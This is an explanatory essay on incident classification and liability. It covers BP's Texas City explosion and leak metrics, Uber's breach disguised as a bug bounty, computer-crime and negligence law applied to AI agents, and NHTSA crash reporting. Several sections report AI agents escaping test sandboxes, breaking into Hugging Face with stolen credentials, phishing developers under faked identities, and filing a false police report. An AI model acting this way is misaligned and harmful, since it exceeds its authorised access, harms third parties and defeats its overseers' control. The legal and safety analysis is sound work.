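After Three Mile Island, American regulators had to work out how much radiation had left the plant, but oil refineries in the early 2000s seldom gave as much attention to their leaks. They judged safety mainly by how many workers got hurt. BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was doing well by that measure when part of it exploded on March 23, 2005.

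### A tower filled to 158 feet

That morning, operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without drawing any off, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The tower's level gauge could read only the bottom nine feet, and it showed the level falling while the tower filled. At 1:04 p.m. the control room display showed 7.9 feet when the liquid was at 158 feet, and a backup alarm never sounded.

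The liquid overflowed into a pipe, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves. The valves sent the liquid to a drum whose stack vented straight into the air. The drum overfilled, liquid shot out of the stack, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All 15 were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

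### "Best ever" safety

In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". The number of leaks recorded at the refinery rose 52 percent in two years, from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. BP had both sets of figures, but measured safety by injuries in its incentive schemes.

An injury rate mostly reflects common accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions. Process safety is the separate discipline of preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. Such disasters are too rare to affect the injury rate in a normal year. BP's formula also gave a death the same weight as an injury. Three people died at Texas City in 2004, but the site's bonuses still went up.

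The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel and chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. The panel did not think BP was unusual in this, since federal rules required companies to track injuries but not leaks.

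The refinery's business plan of March 15, 2005, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's executives had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, also concentrated on sites with high injury rates. It had made only one planned process safety inspection of the refinery, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

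The refinery had also misclassified or failed to record its clearest warnings. Flammable material had escaped from the same stack in eight earlier incidents. Staff reported five as environmental releases and did not enter the other three in any BP database. The company investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. An environmental report might establish how much pollution escaped, but it gives people little reason to ask why the equipment overflowed. Operators also did not report that the liquid level in the tower had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years.

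The true number of leaks was probably higher than 607. The Baker panel thought BP's system probably missed incidents, and the refinery admitted in its plan that staff were not reporting everything "in fear of consequences". The size of the increase is less certain, because better reporting could explain part of the rise in recorded leaks, as the FAA argued about its controllers' errors.

Telling BP to count something else would not have been enough, because its refineries counted differently. At the end of 2005, Carson reported 362 overdue pipe inspections and Toledo reported 1,803. Carson counted whole piping systems, whereas Toledo counted the individual points where inspectors measure a pipe's thickness, and one system can have thousands of those points. A third refinery, Whiting, kept both counts and had 250 overdue inspections by system and 51,870 by measurement point.

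### A joint standard and a walkout

In March 2007 the Chemical Safety Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers, the main refinery union, jointly write a national standard for measuring process safety. It wanted some of the measures to be suitable for public reporting. It also wanted government, environmental groups, public interest groups and scientists on the drafting committee.

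The union took part in 10 of 11 meetings and conference calls over about two years, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*. It walked out on August 4, 2009. It complained that industry had too many votes and that API had excluded environmental and public groups (Occupational Health & Safety's *Steelworkers, API Part Ways on Refinery Fatigue Standard*, 2009). Union official Gary Beevers said API and the industry "did not understand the meaning of consensus". API replied that the union was making demands "directly tied to the national oil bargaining strategy" (Oil & Gas Journal's *USW withdraws from refinery safety talks with API*).

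API's charge was somewhat plausible, because the same talks covered a second standard, on fatigue, and unions bargain over working hours. But the union was largely right about the committee. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, which covers decisions from 2012 and 2013, found that even before the walkout the membership was "far too heavily weighted towards industry representatives." The committee had no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups, and no statisticians, although its task was to design statistics.

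API continued without the union and published Recommended Practice 754 in April 2010. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved it, but ANSI checks only whether a committee followed the proper procedure, not the quality of the content. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board kept its recommendation open in the hope of a better revision. Its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) closed the recommendation, accepting the third edition as an adequate alternative. Regulators and environmental groups were still not taking part, but the board now noted that API had invited wide participation and that nobody could be forced to join.

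### Any material that leaves its container

The standard is based on one concept, loss of primary containment. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) defines this as an unplanned or uncontrolled release of any material, including steam and hot water, from the tank, pipe, vessel or other equipment designed to hold it. Oil that spills from a tank into the walled area built to catch it counts even though the second barrier worked, and so does a release through a relief valve that opens as designed.

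The standard sorts events into four tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with the greatest consequences | Public reporting |
| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as smaller leaks or a process exceeding its safe limits | Internal |
| 4 | Weaknesses in management and discipline, such as overdue safety work | Internal |

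A release of any size belongs in Tier 1 if it kills a worker, causes an injury that makes someone miss a day of work, puts a member of the public in hospital, leads officials to order an evacuation, or causes a fire or explosion with at least $100,000 in direct damage. A large enough release also belongs in Tier 1, even if it hurts nobody.

A large release through a relief valve counts as Tier 1 only if it also has a consequence such as liquid falling to the ground or a discharge to a potentially unsafe place. Each of the eight earlier releases at Texas City would have been a loss of containment, but its tier would have depended on how much came out and where it went. Staff could still have reported the releases to environmental regulators, but that would not have determined whether they counted as safety events.

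Companies record the cause in a separate part of the form, where they pick one to three causal factors from a list that includes poor communication at a shift change and the lack of a hazard analysis. A dispute about the cause therefore does not change the event's tier. A company can also tick several consequences, such as an injury and a fire, for a single event, which still counts as one event.

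### How much propane, and how fast

The size test depends on the material, the place and the rate of release. For the most poisonous gases, 5 kilograms outdoors is enough for Tier 1. For propane, a flammable gas, the outdoor thresholds are 500 kilograms in any one hour for Tier 1 and 50 kilograms for Tier 2. The indoor thresholds are lower, at 50 and 25 kilograms, because gas is more dangerous in a confined space with people close by.

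Suppose 600 kilograms of propane leaks from a pipe at a steady rate. Nobody is hurt, nothing catches fire, and officials don't order an evacuation.

| Duration of the leak | Released in any one hour | Tier outdoors | Tier indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 600 kg | 1 | 1 |
| 3 hours | 200 kg | 2 | 1 |
| 24 hours | 25 kg | Below Tier 2 | 2 |

The same amount of gas released outdoors can thus be classified in three different ways, depending on how fast it leaks. This makes some sense, because a slow leak in the open air has more time to disperse before it can form an explosive cloud. Once someone has estimated the rate, classifying the leak takes no further judgment, unlike rating a near miss on INES.

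A fixed threshold also puts nearly identical leaks in different tiers. A leak of 499 kilograms in an hour is Tier 2, though it is hardly safer than a Tier 1 leak of 500. Companies often have to estimate how much gas escaped, so a company whose estimate is close to the threshold has an incentive to look for a lower figure.

### Weak evidence that the counts predict accidents

The number of leaks at Texas City rose by half in the two years before the explosion. This is the obvious argument for counting leaks, but it is a single case, picked out after the disaster. The Baker panel also found that BP's Toledo refinery had 99 leaks in 2005, more than five times as many as Carson, the highest of the other four refineries. Toledo had a fatal naphtha fire in 2022, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) links to the lessons of Texas City. But an accident 17 years later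 is very weak evidence about whether the leak count was a useful warning.

The panel wrote that past process accidents are a poor guide to future ones because such accidents are rare and often have unrelated causes. It recommended leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, which can reveal a weakness before anything leaks, but called them "not absolutely predictive".

A serious problem with Tiers 1 and 2 is that the events are rare. To compare sites, companies divide the number of events by the hours worked and multiply by 200,000, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that most sites, and perhaps most companies, would have too few events for this rate to mean much. If a refinery averages two Tier 1 events a year and they occur independently, chance alone will give it none in about one year in seven, and four or more about as often.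 Its managers could be praised for the first result and blamed for the second without having changed anything.

Tier 3 events would make better statistics because they are more numerous, but the standard lets each site define its own. Outsiders therefore get consistently defined figures only for events that are too rare for useful comparison. The board also complained that the public measures leave out leaks that a safeguard kept below the threshold and emissions that a permit allows.

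Changes in the definitions also make trends harder to read. The second edition raised the Tier 1 threshold for fire damage from $25,000 to $100,000, according to Chemical Processing. If a refinery had several $50,000 fires every year, its Tier 1 count would have fallen when the new edition took effect, even though it had just as many fires.

There is slightly better evidence that measuring something changes how managers behave. In 2002 the Texas City refinery completed 95 percent of its process safety tasks on time. BP dropped that figure from its bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the rate had fallen to 79 percent. The refinery's process safety manager linked the decline to the change in bonuses. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found staff ticking off safety steps they had not carried out, so a high completion rate does not guarantee that staff did the work.

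It is harder to tell whether the standard has made refineries safer. The board closed its recommendation in 2022 after reviewing the text of the third edition, and cited no accident figures. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reported that the board had successfully closed 25 of its 26 Texas City recommendations by April 2025, but this count measures how the recipients responded and doesn't show whether accidents fell.

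Adoption is also voluntary. API's annual report gives only industry totals, so a refinery's neighbours cannot use it to look up their own plant. Leaks may still be under-reported because the counts depend on employees to report the ones they notice. The board wanted the standard to include a binding ban on reprisals against these employees, and found its wording too weak.

### An open valve and an open connection

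For AI agents, the most useful idea here is that a loss of containment can be reportable whatever its cause and, unlike a loss of control under SB 53, even if it causes no harm. A valve that someone left open and a pipe that burst both count as losses of containment, so a similar rule for AI could have covered both Anthropic's open connection and OpenAI's break-out, whether or not either was an "escape". But software has no agreed equivalent of the threshold of 500 kilograms in an hour. A regulator could count agents, hours online or outside computers reached, and each measure would rank the 2026 incidents differently. The regulator would also have to decide whether to copy API's exemption for research laboratories, which could exclude the tests in which those incidents happened.

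## Uber's 2016 data breach recorded as a bug bounty, and liability for unauthorised access

BP's staff at Texas City had filed some safety warnings as environmental releases. Uber's security chief was more deliberate in how he categorised a 2016 data breach. After hackers stole personal data from the company, he helped draft an agreement that described the theft as research, and Uber paid the hackers through its bug bounty programme.

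A bug bounty is a company's offer to pay outside researchers who find and report flaws in its systems. The company publishes rules in advance, which typically list the systems researchers may probe and forbid them to take more data than they need to prove a flaw exists. If a researcher keeps to the rules, the company learns of a weakness and has no victims to notify.

### The same theft twice

In 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's cloud storage in public code on GitHub and used it to download information about tens of thousands of drivers, as Judge McKeown (2025) recounted in the federal appeals court ruling *USA v. Sullivan*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating Uber's data security. The following year Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, as its security chief. Sullivan gave the FTC a presentation,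 testified about how Uber encrypted its data, and supervised at least two of the company's official statements.

In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same type of key, and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They also took the personal details of 57 million customers, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (2025).

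Sullivan and colleagues tracked the hackers down and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to sign it and promise to delete the data. The agreement called the hack "research" into "vulnerabilities" and did not mention that the hackers had downloaded data.

That omission mattered because state laws generally require a company to notify people whose names and driver's licence numbers have been stolen, but not when a researcher only reports a flaw. Uber also had a duty to tell the FTC, as the company later conceded, and the new theft contradicted what it had told the agency about encryption. Sullivan's team recognised that the news would "play very badly based on previous assertions". Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC repeating that the data was encrypted.

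Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but did not tell the company's general counsel. When Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded no data. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public, more than a year after it happened.

The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared another with more reporting duties. In 2018 Uber also agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia. One of the hackers pleaded guilty to computer crime in 2019. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a known felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

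### Why permission has to come first

A person can commit misprision only if someone else has committed a felony. Sullivan's lawyers argued that the agreement had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. They added that even if this was legally wrong, Sullivan had reasonably believed it.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected both arguments in 2025. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", and McKeown held that this depends on whether the person had permission at the moment of access. If companies could change permission afterwards, a thief could demand to be declared a researcher as part of the ransom, and a company could withdraw permission from an honest researcher who had tested its systems the day before. On Sullivan's belief, McKeown reasoned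 that an agreement sincerely meant to authorise the download would have mentioned it. The court now quotes the ruling on timing in its model jury instructions (Ninth Circuit, 2025).

The court did not decide whether a bounty programme can authorise access in advance, because nobody claimed that Uber's programme had done so. The ruling therefore does not assure researchers who rely on such programmes that the rules protect them, although it gives them some protection from changes to those rules.

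The defence also argued that the jury might have convicted Sullivan of obstruction merely for keeping quiet, although he had no personal duty to inform the FTC. The court did not decide this question because it reasoned that any jury that found he had withheld information to influence the investigation must also have found that he caused Uber to break its own duty.

The case worried security professionals, and two industry groups, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Security Innovation Network, took part in the appeal as outside parties. A common fear was that a security chief could face prison for a disclosure decision that executives and lawyers normally share. Kalanick knew about the agreement, which gives that fear some basis. But Sullivan also kept the general counsel uninformed and approved false statements, so his conviction is a poor guide to what would happen to a security chief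 who openly argues that an incident is minor and fails to persuade a regulator.

In March 2026, Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction. In a reply brief that June, he accused the government of misrepresenting the appeal ruling, according to MLex's *Former Uber security chief pushes for US Supreme Court review of conviction* (2026). The Supreme Court's docket, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), shows that the justices were due to consider the petition on June 25.

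The rule that later consent cannot authorise earlier access also applies to AI agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he does not plan to sue OpenAI, but that does not make the July break-in authorised access. Paying Hugging Face to call the attack a security test would not have made it authorised either.

The law against concealment is harder to apply to agents. If an agent's break-in is not a felony because no person intended it, an employee who hides it cannot be guilty of misprision, which requires concealing a felony. Obstruction does not require an underlying felony, but it does require a pending federal proceeding that the employee knows about and tries to impede. In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents'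 Hugging Face Breach* (2026). An employee who deliberately mislabelled an intrusion to mislead that investigation could be in much the same position as Sullivan.

### Whose intent counts under American law

The hackers who breached Uber knew they were breaking in. An AI agent's conduct can look identical, but it is unclear whose state of mind a court should examine. The CFAA contains several offences, each with its own state-of-mind requirement. The four most relevant to agents are listed here in simplified form.

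| Part of the CFAA | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intent to access |
| (a)(4) | Accessing a protected computer without authorisation to further a fraud | Knowledge, and intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Transmitting code that damages a protected computer | Knowing transmission, and intent to damage |
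| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a protected computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intent to access, and recklessness about damage |

(A "protected computer" includes practically any computer connected to the internet.)

OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. If a person had done this on purpose, it would clearly fall under (a)(2). But OpenAI's staff did not order the attack, and a company's intent is normally based on the intent of the people who act for it.

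One possible answer is recklessness. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggested in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company might be liable under (a)(5)(B) if it disabled a capable model's safeguards, left the model some internet access and told it to exploit software. They thought both popular accounts of the July break-in, "rogue AI" and "human hubris", supported liability.

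Recklessness in (a)(5)(B) applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't entirely resolve this difficulty. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of the creator of a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction. In 2021 a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car. But the program's creator had released it to spread to other people's computers, and Porsche had meant to send its update, so both cases support liability for unintended damage better than for unintended access.

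Another answer is wilful blindness, in which a defendant deliberately avoids confirming a fact. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes a user who orders a hack, a user who gives vague instructions to an agent known to be capable of hacking, and an operator who neither authorised nor anticipated what the agent did. The law firm thinks intent would be easy to prove against the user who ordered the hack and hard to prove against the operator, unless the operator had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

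In early May, OpenAI could plausibly say that it did not anticipate agents misusing its package server. But by July 7, when it restarted the test, its staff had seen forbidden internet access and a takeover of that server. Its responders had also investigated the alarms and tried to close the hole, so the restart looks more like poor judgement than deliberate ignorance.

A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, makes the more radical proposal of asking whether the AI itself had the required intent and attributing that intent to the company running it. The agent's description of its attack as "arguably unauthorized" would then be strong evidence against OpenAI. But liability would depend on what a model believed, and Anthropic had to revise its account of a model's beliefs after six weeks of study. An operator might even have a defence if its model had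 persuaded itself that everything was simulated.

A June 2026 executive order told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it did not change what prosecutors have to prove. By early December 2026, no court had ruled on how to establish intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when an autonomous agent carried out an intrusion that nobody ordered.

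### When the user is responsible

The nearest appellate decision concerned an assistant in the AI company Perplexity's browser that can buy things on Amazon for users. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow the assistant on its site, and sued when the assistant kept using it. A trial judge temporarily barred the assistant, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that order on August 4, 2026. It held that when someone sends the assistant to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports. The court reached the same view under California's computer crime law. It decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the case was not over.

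This reasoning suits misuse, where a person has chosen the target. Applied to the 2025 espionage campaign, it would shift attention from Anthropic to the hackers who used Claude Code. It is less helpful for the 2026 tests, because the assistant in the Amazon case could not operate without its user's direction, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. Holding the user responsible also does not help OpenAI, which was running its own agents, though it might help Anthropic over the British test, since AISI was using Mythos 5.

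Defendants can still draw a general argument from the decision. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court warned that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law against hacking and that judges should be careful about extending it to new technologies.

### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

A person commits the basic offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 if they cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. Recklessness therefore has a limited role in the Act, much as it does in the CFAA.

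Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concluded that an incident like OpenAI's does not appear to meet the basic offence's intent requirement. The law firm saw a possible gap in the Act, because a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of serious harm might not be committing an offence.

AISI's test raises the question for a British body. Its staff chose to open the internet connection, but nothing suggests that they meant an agent to plant malware in a stranger's project. When the incident became public, the Cabinet Office did not immediately answer a reporter's questions about whether anyone had contacted the police over possible offences under the Act (The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*). No British court has decided how the Act applies to an agent that acts without orders.

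### Negligence, foreseeability and the tester's care

Liability is easier to establish in civil law, because negligence does not require intent. A claimant must show that a company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm and that this failure caused a loss. The category given to an incident affects which of these facts the two sides dispute.

Calling the Hugging Face break-in an escape draws attention to whether OpenAI should have expected its agents to get out of the sandbox and whether its barriers were good enough. OpenAI can defend itself by presenting the sandbox as a precaution, but a claimant can ask why it failed again within about a day of being repaired.

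Some evidence of foreseeability was public. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points out that the ExploitGym paper, published in May with OpenAI among its contributors, had recorded agents attacking through routes they had not been assigned. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in those tests, but 90 did not count because it had used a different flaw from the intended one. Exploiting the wrong flaw in an assigned target is quite different from attacking another company, so the paper is only moderate evidence. OpenAI staff's observations in May and June are much stronger evidence.

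Describing an event as the product of a permissive test draws attention to the tester's choices, such as AISI's decisions to switch off safeguards and allow internet access. The date also matters because AISI's runs began to go wrong two days after Mishcon de Reya predicted, on July 23, that the next organisation in OpenAI's position would find it harder to plead ignorance. A claimant could also quote AISI's admission that it was too slow to reconsider the risk.

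But a negligence claimant must show a loss, and AISI found no resulting harm. Like SB 53's loss-of-control class, negligence law therefore does not cover carelessness that causes no harm. A tester can be extremely careless and owe nothing if a stranger happens to notice the malware in time.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks considered and the names of those who approved it, because this can help rebut a charge of recklessness. The same record could also prove that the company foresaw the danger, so its value depends on whether the precautions were sensible.

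Classifying an incident as misalignment directs attention to how the developer trained the model and what it knew about the model's tendencies. In California, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains.

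A victim may struggle to prove any of this because, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed, the company that caused the incident usually holds the main evidence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is less worried, telling Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's software. That comparison works best when an agent has plainly broken into someone's server, and less well when the court has to divide fault between a developer and a contractor, since the break-in looks the same whichever of them left the connection open.

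### Defective products and broken contracts

Under product liability, a claimant may not have to prove carelessness, but generally has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused injury or damage. This theory suits a model that customers can buy. However, most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model, and even the released models in the 2026 tests lacked their usual filters. A defendant could argue that the harm came from an experiment, not a product.

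Another form of strict liability, for dangerous activities, avoids that argument because it does not depend on a sale. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, examines it as an alternative to negligence for companies that develop large AI models, including models they use only internally. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for adopting it. Under such a rule, it would matter much less to a court whether an event was an escape or an operational failure. Claimants would still have to prove their losses and what caused them, as they do after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

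Contracts mainly affect how the companies that ran a test divide liability among themselves. If a victim sued Anthropic over the open connection, Anthropic could try to recover some of the money from Irregular. Whether it succeeded would depend on which company had agreed to isolate the test environment. Anthropic's July description of a "misunderstanding" suggests shared fault, while its August description of a misconfiguration in the contractor's environment would help its case more.

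The victims have no contract with either company. Lowenstein Sandler therefore recommends that businesses ask their AI suppliers to promise to notify them of any incident that starts in a testing contractor's environment and reaches theirs. But a business that has never dealt with an AI developer has no supplier to ask. Insurance may not help either. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) raises the question of whether insurers will treat an intrusion by a model as a traditional cyber event.

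### The first lawsuits

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant against OpenAI, but it was not suing, so a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) relayed CNBC's view that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

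LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes [it] to be accessed". The quoted phrase fits a company whose agents did the hacking. LASST also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. Even without that defence available to OpenAI, LASST still has to show that the company acted knowingly, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face had stopped it.

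LASST must also show that it was injured itself. According to Bot Mutiny, the group says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. OpenAI may dispute whether that is enough. LASST is asking for a court order against further unauthorised access, but not for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

On November 12 four other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the state's unfair competition law. One of them, Public Citizen, had petitioned the nuclear regulator after Three Mile Island. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) groups the July break-in with other "loss of control" events, such as a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. That category is broad enough to support a claim against the whole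 industry without distinguishing faulty tests from faulty models.

California's attorney general chose the opposite emphasis in the suit filed four days later, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests. Because the state relies on unfair competition and public nuisance (interference with rights a community shares) instead of a hacking law, it does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

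California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged violations and an order to change OpenAI's practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI has acknowledged as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to about $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order would probably matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

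Other states are using consumer protection law too. *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had broken the state's law. Florida, which had already sued OpenAI in June, asked a court in September to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

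By early December 2026, none of these lawsuits had led to a ruling on liability or a public settlement, and no prosecutor had announced criminal charges over the July break-ins. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that existing law might offer no clear answer.

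## Which self-driving car crashes count, and Cruise's incomplete report

In December 2016, Uber and California disagreed about how to classify the company's self-driving cars. On December 14, Uber put a fleet of self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco, with a person in each car ready to take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote to Uber the same day, ordering it to "cease the operations" until it had a testing permit, according to Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

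Uber replied that it did not need a permit. According to Reed (2016), in *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*, Uber argued that the rules were meant for fully autonomous vehicles, while its own cars used something closer to the driver aids already on the market. The label mattered because companies with a permit had to report crashes and every occasion on which a driver took control, and these reports became public, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California* explains.

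As Uber said, its cars could not yet drive themselves without supervision. But if a supervising driver exempted a car from the rules, a company could avoid reporting while its system was unfinished and most likely to make mistakes. Twenty other manufacturers were testing in the state with permits, according to The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet*. The DMV offered to process an application in as little as three days, but Uber still refused to apply. On December 21, the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, which ended the tests without a court ruling on what "autonomous" meant.

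### Driver assistance and automated driving

*Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current crash-reporting order from the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), classifies vehicles by their level on a driving-automation scale from SAE, an engineering society.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed at the same time, in some circumstances | Stays fully engaged in driving throughout |
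| 3 | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

Level 2 is driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. The order counts a prototype as automated driving if the finished version is meant to be Level 3 or higher, whether or not a safety driver is present. This closes the loophole that Uber tried to use.

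In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating the self-driving company Avride over 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Under Uber's 2016 argument, none of the cars in those crashes would have counted as autonomous. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because its software could change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

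The prototype rule depends on what the company intends to build, so a developer's prototypes stay in Level 2 if it says the system will always require an attentive driver. NHTSA also warns on its data page that some companies have mislabeled Level 2 systems as automated driving in their reports, and others have done the reverse.

### The 30-second rule

NHTSA issued the first version of the order in June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Only the companies it names have to report, not drivers. The order applies to crashes on public roads and plainly covers those of prototypes. The EU AI Act is less clear about experimental agents that reach the real world, because it has a research exemption.

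A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds. Suppose a car is heading for a stopped lorry and its driver-assistance system switches off two seconds before impact. The company could truthfully say that the system was off at impact, but that would not exempt it from reporting the crash. The current definition of "engaged" also includes a failed attempt to switch the system on.

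The rule will include some crashes that the system did not cause, such as one where the driver took control 20 seconds before the crash and then ran a red light. Including them is reasonable because a report does not assign blame, and NHTSA can look at the details before deciding whether to investigate. The company still reports when the system was engaged, so the rule works only if the car keeps good records and the company reports them honestly.

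### Deadlines and the 2025 changes

The original order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required an update on the tenth day. A 2023 amendment added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). NHTSA loosened the rules again from June 16, 2025.

| Most serious result | May 2023 to June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
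|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 1 day, with an update at 10 days | 5 days |
| Air bag deployment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving, no report for driver assistance |
| Other property damage, automated driving | Following month | Following month, with exceptions for minor damage |
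| Other property damage, driver assistance | No report | No report |

The exceptions for minor damage apply when the company expects damage of $1,000 or less, but it must still report such a crash if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

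NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) gives the reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies also usually contacted the agency directly about the most notable crashes. Some had argued that a one-day deadline made errors more likely, which is plausible in general but does not explain Cruise's incomplete report.

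### What the crash counts can and cannot support

The reports help investigators spot possible defects, but they are a poor basis for ranking companies by safety. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes them as an early-warning mechanism not designed for normalised comparisons.

One reason is that the order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. If one company has 50 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 20 in 1 million, the first has more crashes but only a quarter of the crash rate. Anyone who sees only the crash reports would wrongly rank the first company as worse.

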